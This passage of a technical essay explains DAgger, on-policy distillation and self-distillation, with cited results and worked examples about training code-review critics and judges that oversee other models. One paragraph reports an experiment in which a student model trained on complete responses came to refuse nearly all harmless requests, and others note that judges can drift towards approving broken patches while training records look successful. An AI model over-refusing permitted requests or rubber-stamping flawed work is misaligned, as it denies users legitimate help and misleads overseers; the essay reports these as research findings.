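DAgger counts all disagreements with the expert equally, even though some mistakes can't be undone even by a competent expert. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert always chooses "straight on", which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that immediately drives off the cliff can have a low error rate.

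Their alternative, AggreVaTe, trains the learner on the cost of actions instead of on the expert's choices. The learner runs until a random moment, tries an action and hands over to the expert, who finishes the task. The total cost from that moment on is the expert's *cost-to-go*, and the next policy learns to choose actions that keep it low. Driving off the cliff then has a high cost, no matter how predictable the rest of the run is.

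Cost-to-go can mislead a learner that will never drive as well as the expert. Suppose a short, narrow road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert reaches the goal sooner by the narrow road, so AggreVaTe steers the learner towards it. The learner falls off, though it could have managed the longer road.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners of this kind, such as robots with a different body or poorer sensors than the human they copy. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and it can learn only through practice which ones are serious. That practice can be wasted if it starts from the expert's states, since a robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never get there. In the paper's experiments, learners did better when practice also started from states they could reach, taken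 from recordings of less expert behavior.

An expert may also know something the learner doesn't. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) uses a puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The teacher knows which door, and the student doesn't but could find out by listening. The teacher has no reason to listen, so it never demonstrates listening, and the student learns to pick a door at random. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this problem the *imitation gap*. DAgger does not close the gap, because the teacher still picks a door in every new state. A teacher with the reference solution in its prompt could leave a critic with the same gap, by naming a bug without running the test that would have revealed it.

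### When plain imitation is enough

The $T^2$ penalty was long the main theoretical argument for interactive methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can avoid it. Their version minimises the log loss, as teacher forcing does. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

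$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$J$ now counts reward instead of cost, $n$ is the number of recorded expert runs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could represent, and $R$ is the most reward a run can earn. $T$ does not appear in the formula. If a run earns a single point for a correct final answer, $R=1$ and its length makes no difference. If every step can earn a point, $R=T$ and the loss grows linearly with $T$.

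The improvement comes from counting mistakes per run instead of per step. A 1% error rate over 100 steps could mean that 1% of runs are wrong throughout, or that mistakes are spread evenly and 63% of runs contain at least one. Only the second case can greatly lower the average score. Foster and colleagues therefore bound the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is acting, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. Training on the expert's runs controls it directly. If the chance of disagreement is 1%, the learner loses on average at most 1 point of a possible 100.

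Several conditions have to hold:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as a Transformer does. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, the quadratic penalty can return, and DAgger can do better.
- The expert must be deterministic. With a randomising expert and rewards at every step, the number of runs needed can still grow with $T^2$, but interactive methods face the same limit.

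Under these conditions, no interactive method improves on cloning in general. Foster and colleagues lengthened a walking simulation and an Atari game from 50 to 500 steps, and the cloned policies did no worse relative to the expert. Longer sequences did hurt performance on a task that involved closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the more complex policy needed.

DAgger can still do better than cloning on particular problems. If the expert starts with complicated actions that hardly matter, a cloned policy has to learn them all, while a DAgger learner can get them wrong and learn a simple way to recover.

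The comparison also depends on how labels are counted. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count each labelled state instead of each complete run. If an interactive label takes $C$ times as much effort as a recorded one, their version of DAgger has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$. In the 100-step example, where each step is worth up to a point, $R/u$ is 50. When only the final verdict earns a point, $R$ is 1, and interaction is worthwhile only if a single mistake rarely changes the outcome. In simulated walking and running tasks, their method often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

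If the learner cannot represent the expert, its error can again grow with the output length $T$. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that next-token training can then produce an error over whole outputs about $T$ times that of the best model available to the learner. Any objective that adds up losses step by step has the same limit, including those used in interactive imitation, so asking the expert more questions won't generally fix a student that is too small. In robotics, where actions such as steering angles are continuous, cloning errors can grow exponentially with $T$, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). With discrete tokens, they grow at most polynomially.

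Interaction helps much more when the expert makes random slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that takes an action from some noise distribution with probability $\eta$ at each step, and a learner meant to match the expert without the slips. Over $T$ steps, cloning can need about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$ times as much data as it would with a clean expert. For 100 steps, that is a factor of about 3 if $\eta$ is 1% and nearly 190 if it is 5%. One intuition is that at the 5% rate, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings are free of slips. If the learner can instead query the expert in the states it reaches itself, the data it needs grows only polynomially with $T$.

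Their experiments are rather extreme. In one, a model had to learn to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher with a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and after one error the rest of the teacher's answer was noise. Their interactive method reached perfect accuracy. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation both learned nothing, so training on the student's own outputs was not enough by itself. The difference was that in their method the student always chose its most likely token while generating, as it would in use.

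I would not extend this result to every imperfect teacher. It requires knowing what the noise looks like or assuming that wrong answers are widely scattered. A stronger model that overlooks the same kind of bug every time satisfies neither condition, and asking it more often would only repeat the mistake.

### A long review and a one-token verdict

Suppose a critic takes 20 steps to review the earlier patch, whose date function returns nothing for a blank field. At step 3 it wrongly notes that the function returns an empty string. At step 8 it sees that the export code can handle empty strings and calls the code safe. At step 15 it decides that a missing test for blank fields is unimportant. Both of these later conclusions would be reasonable if step 3 were right. A critic trained only on a stronger model's reviews has seen few such misreadings, so it has had little practice in correcting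 them.

To apply DAgger, the stronger model would read the patch and the critic's review up to each point, then write the next step. After step 3, a good label would be "Check the return value again: a blank field gives nothing, so the export may crash." This works only if the stronger model notices the critic's misreading instead of building on it. One could partly check this by having the stronger model finish each review and keeping only the reviews whose verdict agrees with tests. A critic can easily withdraw a note in its own reasoning, so $u$ is small there, but it can't take back a comment that a programmer has already acted on.

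Shortening the context is an easier remedy for some tasks. In further running-sum tests, Sinha and colleagues found that models kept going for longer when they saw only the most recent turns, and therefore fewer of their own errors. Prompting them to check themselves did not fully solve the problem. Shortening the context works for the sum because each turn needs only the latest total, but step 15 of a review may depend on something the critic established at step 3. Such facts may be especially easy to corrupt. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserted blocks of text caused far more errors in a counter that models carried from step to step than in the work they did within each step.

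Errors don't compound for an overseer that answers with a single token. A reward model that reads a patch and outputs YES or NO never has to continue from its own answer, so $T=1$, and $T^2\epsilon$ and $T\epsilon$ both equal $\epsilon$. The reward model still needs to train on correctly labelled patches from the overseen model, but not on its own outputs.

A judge that reasons at length before its verdict is closer to the critic. Only the verdict counts, so $R=1$, and under the conditions set by Foster and colleagues, the length of the reasoning would not matter. But a small judge copying a larger, fallible model probably can't represent it exactly, and the larger model's reasoning contains mistakes.

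## On-policy distillation: a stronger teacher grades the student's own text

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do next in every situation the learner reaches. On-policy distillation only needs a teacher that can compute how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's response. Developers often use the method to improve small models' mathematical reasoning, and most of the evidence comes from that use. Judges pose an extra problem because their verdict usually comes last, and the teacher grades it as a continuation of whatever reasoning the judge has just written.

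### One training step

1. The student receives a prompt $x$ and samples a response $y$, as it would in use.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the response in a single pass. At each position $t$ it computes a probability for the token $y_t$, given the prefix $y_{<t}$ that the student wrote.
3. Each token gets a score, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)},$$

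where $\pi_T(y_t)$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ the student's, both given the prompt and the student's prefix.

4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes new responses.

Reinforcement learning on final answers gives one reward for a response that may be thousands of tokens long. On-policy distillation scores every token and doesn't require a known correct answer. Thinking Machines points out that it also saves compute in two ways. The larger teacher only scores text that the smaller student generates, and training can use unfinished responses because no score depends on the ending.

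### Forward and reverse KL

The scores come from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Huszár used in his objection to scheduled sampling. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. At a given prefix, summing over every possible next token $v$,

$$\text{forward: }\mathrm{KL}[\pi_T\|\pi_\theta]=\sum_v\pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)},\qquad \text{reverse: }\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_T]=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

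Suppose a critic has written "This patch breaks the" about a patch that breaks both the export and import functions but not the login page. The table compares two possible students with the teacher.

| | "export" | "import" | "login" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Broad student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

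Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so the narrow student does badly for hardly ever writing "import". Reverse KL weights each word by the student's own probability, so the broad student does badly for blaming the login page 40% of the time. In this example, reverse KL would be better for a reviewer that must avoid false alarms, and forward KL would be better for one that must catch every bug.

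The log-ratio in step 3 estimates reverse KL. When the broad student writes "login", its score is $\ln(0.02/0.40)\approx-3.0$, and when it writes "export" or "import", its score is about $+0.49$. The average score, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is $-0.90$, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Developers can also compare the two models on several likely tokens at each position, or on the whole vocabulary. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as comparing the student's 4 to 64 most likely tokens.

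Reverse KL has trouble teaching a student something it would never have written. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, compare how strongly each divergence pushes up the logit of a token $v$, its raw score before conversion to a probability. Apart from a factor that both share, the push is

$$\pi_T(v)-\pi_\theta(v)\ \text{ for forward KL},\qquad \pi_\theta(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}+\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_T]\right]\ \text{ for reverse KL}.$$

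If there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them 90% probability while the student gives it 0.1%, the push toward that token is about 0.9 under forward KL and 0.009 under reverse KL. The reverse KL push is smaller because its formula multiplies everything by the student's small probability for that token.

Strauss and colleagues tested this with 96 Python functions that first appeared after the student model's release. With forward KL, the student soon named the right function as often as the teacher did, even when it had started out giving the name's first token a probability of 0.001 or less. Reverse KL was much slower, while an equal mixture of the two did about as well as forward KL. On mathematics problems that the student could already solve sometimes, reverse KL matched or beat forward KL with every teacher, and its lead grew with the teacher's size. Forward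 KL seems to push a small student towards reasoning it can't carry out. A critic that has never checked for two processes writing to the same file would resemble the student in the Python test.

Both main versions of the method date from 2023. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Agarwal and colleagues, introduced GKD, which compares teacher and student token by token and works with different divergence measures. *MiniLLM*, by Gu and colleagues, minimises reverse KL over complete responses, so each token's update also reflects the tokens after it. Most developers now train token by token.

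### Results on mathematics problems

Much of the method's popularity comes from one comparison in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team started with a model trained on recorded teacher outputs and compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation as the next stage. AIME'24 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

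| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The distillation stage scored higher for a tenth of the computing time, although someone had to train the larger teacher beforehand.

Thinking Machines replicated the approach in October 2025. Its student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, had already been trained on recorded answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering roughly 77,000 prompts, raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching the same score by training on more recorded answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute.

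Thinking Machines based that range on an extrapolation. It extended the trend from its first 400,000 prompts and estimated that recorded answers would reach 70% at about 2 million, but did not train that far. If the gains levelled off earlier, the true saving would be larger, and with better-chosen examples it could be smaller. The figure of 9 applies when the recorded answers already exist, as they did here, and 30 includes the computation needed for the teacher to write them. Both count arithmetic operations. In GPU-hours, the lower figure would be nearer 18, because GPUs can do the teacher's reading in parallel.

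Xie, Friedman and colleagues, whose comparison appears in the opening section, found almost the reverse. In their experiments, using recorded outputs took far fewer resources and worked nearly as well. The two estimates measure different things. Xie and colleagues measured whole training runs after tuning each method, while Thinking Machines estimated the resources needed to gain the last ten points with a student that had already learned a lot from recorded text.

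### Stronger teachers that don't help

A teacher with higher scores can fail to improve a student. Li and colleagues tried to improve R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on recorded reasoning from a larger one. One teacher was JustRL-1.5B, the same small model after further reinforcement learning. With this teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The other teacher, R1-Distill-7B, was larger and scored slightly higher, but the student did not improve with it.

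An independent experiment gave the same result. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the same student and the same 7B teacher, and the student's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 43.88 to 43.92. When the teacher was a version of that 7B model with extra reinforcement learning, the average rose to 48.05.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that R1-Distill-7B had learned from the same material as the student and had little new to teach it. They then reversed the experiment, with JustRL-1.5B as the student. Distilling the student from its own earlier version erased everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Distilling it from R1-Distill-7B, which scored slightly higher than the student, had the same effect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss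 when JustRL-1.5B, at 51.3% on AIME'24, taught a 7B model that already scored 56.7%, and the student fell to roughly 50%.

The weaker model was still useful for training the student. Feng and colleagues replaced the usual score with the log-ratio of each token's probability under JustRL-1.5B to its probability under an earlier version of that model. This log-ratio is positive for tokens that reinforcement learning had made more likely. The 7B student rose to 63.1% when trained on it, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

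Teacher and student also need fairly similar ways of reasoning. Li and colleagues taught a base model, one without chat training, using two 4B teachers of broadly similar ability. The student learned more from the teacher that had been trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's. In another experiment, the overlap between the teacher's and student's 16 most likely next tokens rose from about 72% to over 91% in successful runs but hardly changed in failed ones.

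Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 recorded teacher responses before on-policy distillation helped a mismatched student and teacher considerably, and the advantage lasted to the end of training. The Qwen team and Thinking Machines had also started with recorded text. On-policy distillation is therefore often a second stage, after off-policy data has brought the student close enough to the teacher for the token scores to be useful.

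It is less clear why the scores fail when the teacher and student don't match. The unhelpful 7B teacher's log-ratios, averaged over a whole response, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the helpful teacher. So a teacher can evidently detect wrong answers fairly well without helping the student. Li and colleagues suspect that the unhelpful teacher's corrections at different tokens partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

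### Teachers that continue the student's mistakes

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own text, so the teacher has to work from prefixes that are unfamiliar to it. Li and colleagues cut off long student responses at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Students learned best when training responses were limited to 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With a limit of 15,000, training became unstable, first at the last tokens and then at earlier ones.

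Errors in the student's text add to the problem of length. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a 4B teacher by having it continue correct and incorrect student solutions from eight points in each. On correct solutions, the teacher reached the right answer at least 93% of the time from every point. On incorrect solutions to problems it could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% with no student text to 29% near the end, while the share of continuations that gave the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. By the paper's estimate, the teacher scored about a third of all training tokens at points from which it seldom reached the right answer.

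The same teacher was much better at criticising these solutions than at continuing them. When the experimenters asked it to list the errors in a prefix, 73 to 81% of the errors it flagged were real, and this share didn't fall where its continuations were worst. (A second model with the reference answer checked the flags. The figures don't show how many errors the teacher missed.)

The paper's method, CriticOPD, uses this difference. The teacher sees the reference answer and critiques a failed solution, and the student rewrites everything after the last error. The teacher then scores the rewrite with the critique in its prompt, while the student learns to produce the rewrite without the critique. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Giving the student the correct answer but no critique led to worse results than ordinary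 distillation.

A simpler protection is to check the teacher before trusting it. In *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), the teacher attempts each prompt several times, and the student learns from the teacher's token scores only if enough attempts succeed. Otherwise the student learns from rewards for correct answers. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) used a verifier to decide when to trust the teacher's scores, and gained 2.9 points over plain reverse KL on short responses. But *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a verifier's signal had little effect in its tests, so the benefit may depend on how often the teacher is wrong.

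These failures qualify Thinking Machines' claim that reverse KL is "unhackable", meaning that a low value always goes with behaviour the teacher rates as likely. A teacher may rate a bad continuation as likely once the student has started it. For example, a language model given repetitive text tends to predict more repetition.

### Scoring one token at a time

The score in step 3 ignores what a token leads to. Minimising reverse KL over complete responses would instead weight the update for token $t$ by

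$$A_t+\sum_{t'>t}A_{t'},$$

so an early mistake would also count against the student through every later token that the teacher found unlikely. Thinking Machines tried giving weight to future tokens and saw no improvement.

Ignoring what comes later makes it harder for the student to learn to recover from a mistake. *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* (Li Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns a high probability to "Wait" after the student makes a mistake. Training can make the student more likely to write "Wait" there. But the next score still applies to the student's original text, which doesn't contain "Wait", so the student gets no practice at the correction that should follow. This happens even with a perfect teacher, and adding up later scores doesn't solve it because the corrected text doesn't exist.

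Including later tokens can also do harm. Strauss and colleagues show this with a student that has to walk down a tree to one particular leaf, going left or right at each of 15 levels. The teacher goes left, the correct way, with probability 0.9999, but after a wrong first turn it picks at random for the rest of the walk. An untrained student picks at random everywhere, so its probabilities match the teacher's after a wrong first turn. Going right at the first step therefore brings a total penalty of about 8.5 in log-ratios, while going left brings about 54 on average, because the student then disagrees with the teacher at 14 more levels. Training on the total penalty initially taught the student to go right, and the student corrected this only after learning the later turns. With token-by-token training, the student learned the correct path quickly.

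Strauss and colleagues found a similar effect in chat models. They trained a small Qwen student on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, using a teacher that refused 17.5% of the harmless ones. The student refused nearly all the harmless requests when trained on complete responses, while token-by-token training moved its refusal rates towards the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions for them differ little. A critic trained on complete responses could drift towards "Looks good to me" for the same reason.

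Token-by-token training isn't always better. If the teacher's preferred solution is hard for the student and another is easy, training that counts later tokens can steer the student to the easy one. Strauss and colleagues also cite a proof by Agrawal and colleagues that, when the student can't match the teacher, training one token at a time can settle on a worse policy. The narrow road between two cliffs in the last section is such a case. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that when training averages several teachers, the best next-token probabilities depend on the possible continuations as well as on the teachers' scores for the token itself.

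### When the verdict follows from bad reasoning

Thinking Machines illustrates its method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and gave a wrong answer. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but it didn't penalise the wrong final answer because that answer was entirely predictable from the arithmetic before it.

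A judge that reasons before its verdict is in the same position. Suppose a judge makes the same mistake as the critic in the last section: it misreads the date function as returning an empty string, and so approves the patch. The scores might look like this:

| Token | Judge's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "empty" (the misreading) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| "approve" (the verdict) | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

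The teacher might reject this patch nearly every time if it reviewed the code itself. In step 2, however, it assigns "approve" a very high probability because the word comes after an argument for approval. The verdict's score measures whether the verdict follows from the judge's reasoning, not whether the verdict is correct.

This is reasonable as long as the teacher catches the misreading. Penalising "approve" at the end of an argument for approval might teach the judge to contradict itself, and a judge that stops misreading the function will probably stop approving the patch anyway. By contrast, a reward based only on the verdict penalises the judge's sound observations along with the mistake.

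If the teacher also gives "empty" a probability of 0.60, every score in the review is close to zero, and the judge learns almost nothing from approving a broken patch. The same can happen when a long, mistaken review makes the teacher more likely to continue the mistake. The training record would show close agreement between teacher and student, which looks like success. Checking the judge's verdict against a known one, such as a test result, would expose the problem, but the basic method doesn't include this check.

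A teacher has little effect on a verdict the student is confident in, even when the teacher disagrees. Cao and colleagues show that the standard update to a sampled token's logit is proportional to $A_t(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's probability for the token. If the student judge gives "approve" 0.98 and the teacher gives it 0.50, the update is $0.67\times0.02$, or about 0.013. In their main experiment, tokens with $p$ above 0.9 made up about 72% of the student's text but received about 2.4% of the total gradient. Their alternative uses the difference between the two probabilities, which would be 0.48 for this verdict. This change raised the average on mathematics benchmarks from 44.4 to 51.8 in the main experiment, and by 1 to 2 points with three other teacher-student pairs. They did not test it on judges.

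A judge could also learn from both a known verdict and the teacher's token scores, much as Akhondzadeh and colleagues' students do. Or the teacher could write a critique of the judge's reasoning, since the teacher in the CriticOPD experiments could often identify errors that it would otherwise have continued.

None of this applies to a reward model that answers YES or NO without reasoning first. The teacher's probability for the verdict then depends only on the artefact, so on-policy distillation has no advantage over training on the teacher's recorded probabilities for the same artefacts.

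### Judges trained by on-policy distillation

Very little work has trained overseers this way with a separate teacher. The most direct example is *RM-OPD* (2026), in which Su, Pan and colleagues trained reward models to write a critique of two responses and pick the better one. They knew of no earlier systematic attempt to use on-policy distillation for reward models.

Su and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train three specialist judges, for mathematics, code and safety, on about 74,000 pairs of responses with known preferences. A single student then wrote its own critiques of the same pairs, and the specialist in that subject scored every token. All the models had 7 billion parameters, so the teachers' advantage came from their specialised training. The main baseline was one judge trained on all three subjects at once by reinforcement learning.

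| Starting model | Reinforcement learning on all subjects | On-policy distillation | The three specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.45 | 75.41 | 77.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.72 | 76.06 | 75.11 |

The figures are average accuracies over 16 sets of test comparisons. Distillation beat joint reinforcement learning by 3 to 4 points with both models, and one student did better than its teachers. Results on other subjects were mixed. The distilled DeepSeek judge did better on a chat test but worse on one of two creative-writing tests.

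The student wasn't trained on the known preferences. Its verdict token received only the specialist's log-ratio, like every other token, so a wrong verdict can go unpenalised. Su and colleagues acknowledge that when a specialist is confidently wrong, the student copies the error. The good results suggest that the specialists corrected enough of the student's reasoning to improve its verdicts too, but the experiment doesn't show how often they failed to penalise a wrong verdict that followed a mistaken critique.

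Part of the gain came from giving the specialists written criteria that the student didn't see. Under the mathematics criteria, the judge should solve the problem before comparing the answers. A specialist that only scores tokens can't follow this instruction, but it can give higher scores when the student starts checking. Adding the criteria raised accuracy by 1.7 points and lengthened the average critique from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens. In one published example, the distilled judge repeatedly reconsidered an algebra problem before it noticed that one response had factored an expression wrongly. The judge trained by reinforcement learning had preferred that response because it was shorter.

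The experiment by Su and colleagues shows that a specialist's token scores can be better than rewards for correct verdicts. It doesn't show that the student's own critiques are better training text than the teacher's, because they didn't train a student on critiques the specialists wrote. The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities, so a company can't use it with a stronger model that returns only text. In their version, both models must use the same tokenizer.

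Related experiments change the teacher or the student. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains judges on their own critiques. The teacher is a copy of the judge that is also given a human annotator's reasons. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the student is the model that answers, and a weak critic's comments help to train it.

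Recorded text from a stronger judge can also help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes judges that first learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger "gold-standard" judge and were then trained with reinforcement learning. When the imitation stage was left out, models trained using the resulting judges learned to score well with them but not with the gold-standard judge.

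## Using the same model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation needs a stronger teacher, and a developer that wants to improve its best model doesn't have one. But the developer may have material that the model hasn't seen, such as reference solutions, test results or human reviewers' notes. In self-distillation with privileged information, one copy of the model, the teacher, reads this material and grades text written by another copy, the student, which hasn't read it. The two copies have the same abilities, so anything new the student learns from the teacher has to come from this material. Researchers disagree about how much of it reaches the student, and most of their evidence again comes from mathematics.

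### A copy that has read the solution

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced on-policy self-distillation in January 2026. The student reads a problem $x$ and writes a response $\hat y$. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. Its prompt contains the problem, a reference solution $y^*$ and a request to solve the problem in its own way, followed by the student's response. As in ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the student's text. Training minimises the average difference between the two copies' predictions:

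$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y^*)}\,\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|}D\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<n})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, $\theta_0$ for their frozen starting values, $\hat y_{<n}$ for the response before position $n$, and $|\hat y|$ for its length in tokens. For $D$, Zhao and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture. If the teacher and student had the same prompt, their predictions would be identical at the start of training and the loss would be zero.

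The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Imitating recorded solutions | 28.0% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| Self-distillation | 30.0% | 50.4% | 52.2% |

The gains are small and probably a little inflated, because Zhao and colleagues tested each trained model every 100 steps and reported its best score. The stronger argument for the method is that it requires generating far fewer tokens. It needs one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while their reinforcement learning used eight of up to 16,384. In a comparison on the 4B model, self-distillation reached similar accuracy with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens.

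### Fine-tuning on one's own samples

A model can also train on its own answers with no hidden solution, no score and no filter. In theory this should change nothing. If $y$ is a sample from the model itself, the average update is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=0.$$

Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts, then trained it on its own answers. Its score on IF-eval, a test of following instructions, fell at every learning rate large enough to be useful.

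Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation, which it did not test separately: updates are zero on average but not individually. Suppose a judge approves half of the patches it sees. A batch of eight verdicts has only a 27% chance of containing exactly four approvals, and any other batch pushes the judge slightly towards approving or rejecting. The remaining samples then come from a different model than the one being trained, which makes them off-policy, and errors can accumulate.

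A model's own samples are more useful for preserving its abilities than for adding new ones. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, mixing in the model's own chat answers preserved its chat abilities better than mixing in answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. With 30% chat data in the mix, its IF-eval score still fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 83%, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This teacher was no stronger than the student had been before training, but it still had the behaviour the student had lost, and it stayed fixed, so it could not drift along with the student.

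### Thinking models that became worse

In July 2026, Kaur, Ri and colleagues reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* results that contradicted the expectation that reference solutions should especially help models that reason at length, since such models can compare approaches and correct themselves. They trained five thinking models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt, and tested them on 90 competition problems with 16 attempts at each.

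| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The drop for OLMo is within the margin of error. Training responses stopped at 4,096 tokens, while test responses could run to almost 39,000, but the short training texts probably don't fully explain the drops. In a second experiment with the same training limit, the smallest model rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the larger Qwen3-8B served as an ordinary teacher, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher also had the solution.

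The damage grew with the amount of information withheld from the student, so a teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than one that saw the full solution. The harm also appeared mainly when models had many tokens to think with. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, but they gained less from longer limits. A teacher with the solution in its prompt can write a short answer and still be right. The students learned to write short answers too, but they didn't have the solution to rely on.

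Kaur and colleagues suggest that the teacher suppresses *forks*, points where several continuations are plausible and could lead to different lines of reasoning. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher's most likely token had a probability below 25%. Giving the teacher the solution cut the median share of forks in Qwen3-4B's thinking text from about 8.3% to 3.5%. Words such as "wait" and "but" often mark forks. In one response that eventually reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution assigned a self-correcting "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did (a log-ratio of −12.7). After training with the larger teacher that had the solution, students used "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9.

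This resembles the tiger puzzle, in which the teacher never demonstrates listening. *PAST* (2026) includes a proof based on a mathematical version of this problem. A response is a string of ten bits and is correct only if all ten are the same. The student flips a fair coin for each bit, so it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher can see the last bit of the student's response in advance and predicts that bit at every position. When this teacher writes a response by itself, it always succeeds. But the student's earlier bits reveal nothing about the last one, so from the student's side the teacher's advice averages out to 50/50. The student already chooses bits with those odds, so it learns nothing from the teacher.

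Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that fork suppression caused the lower scores, and later evidence is mixed. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that the teacher also discouraged these words in short, direct responses, where training helped. Relaxing the loss at these words hardly changed how often students used them.

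### How much of the gain comes from the solution

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that, when switched on, makes them write a long block of reasoning before answering. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, September 2026) varied this setting separately for teacher and student. The figures are averages over three Qwen3 models, and the teacher always had the full solution.

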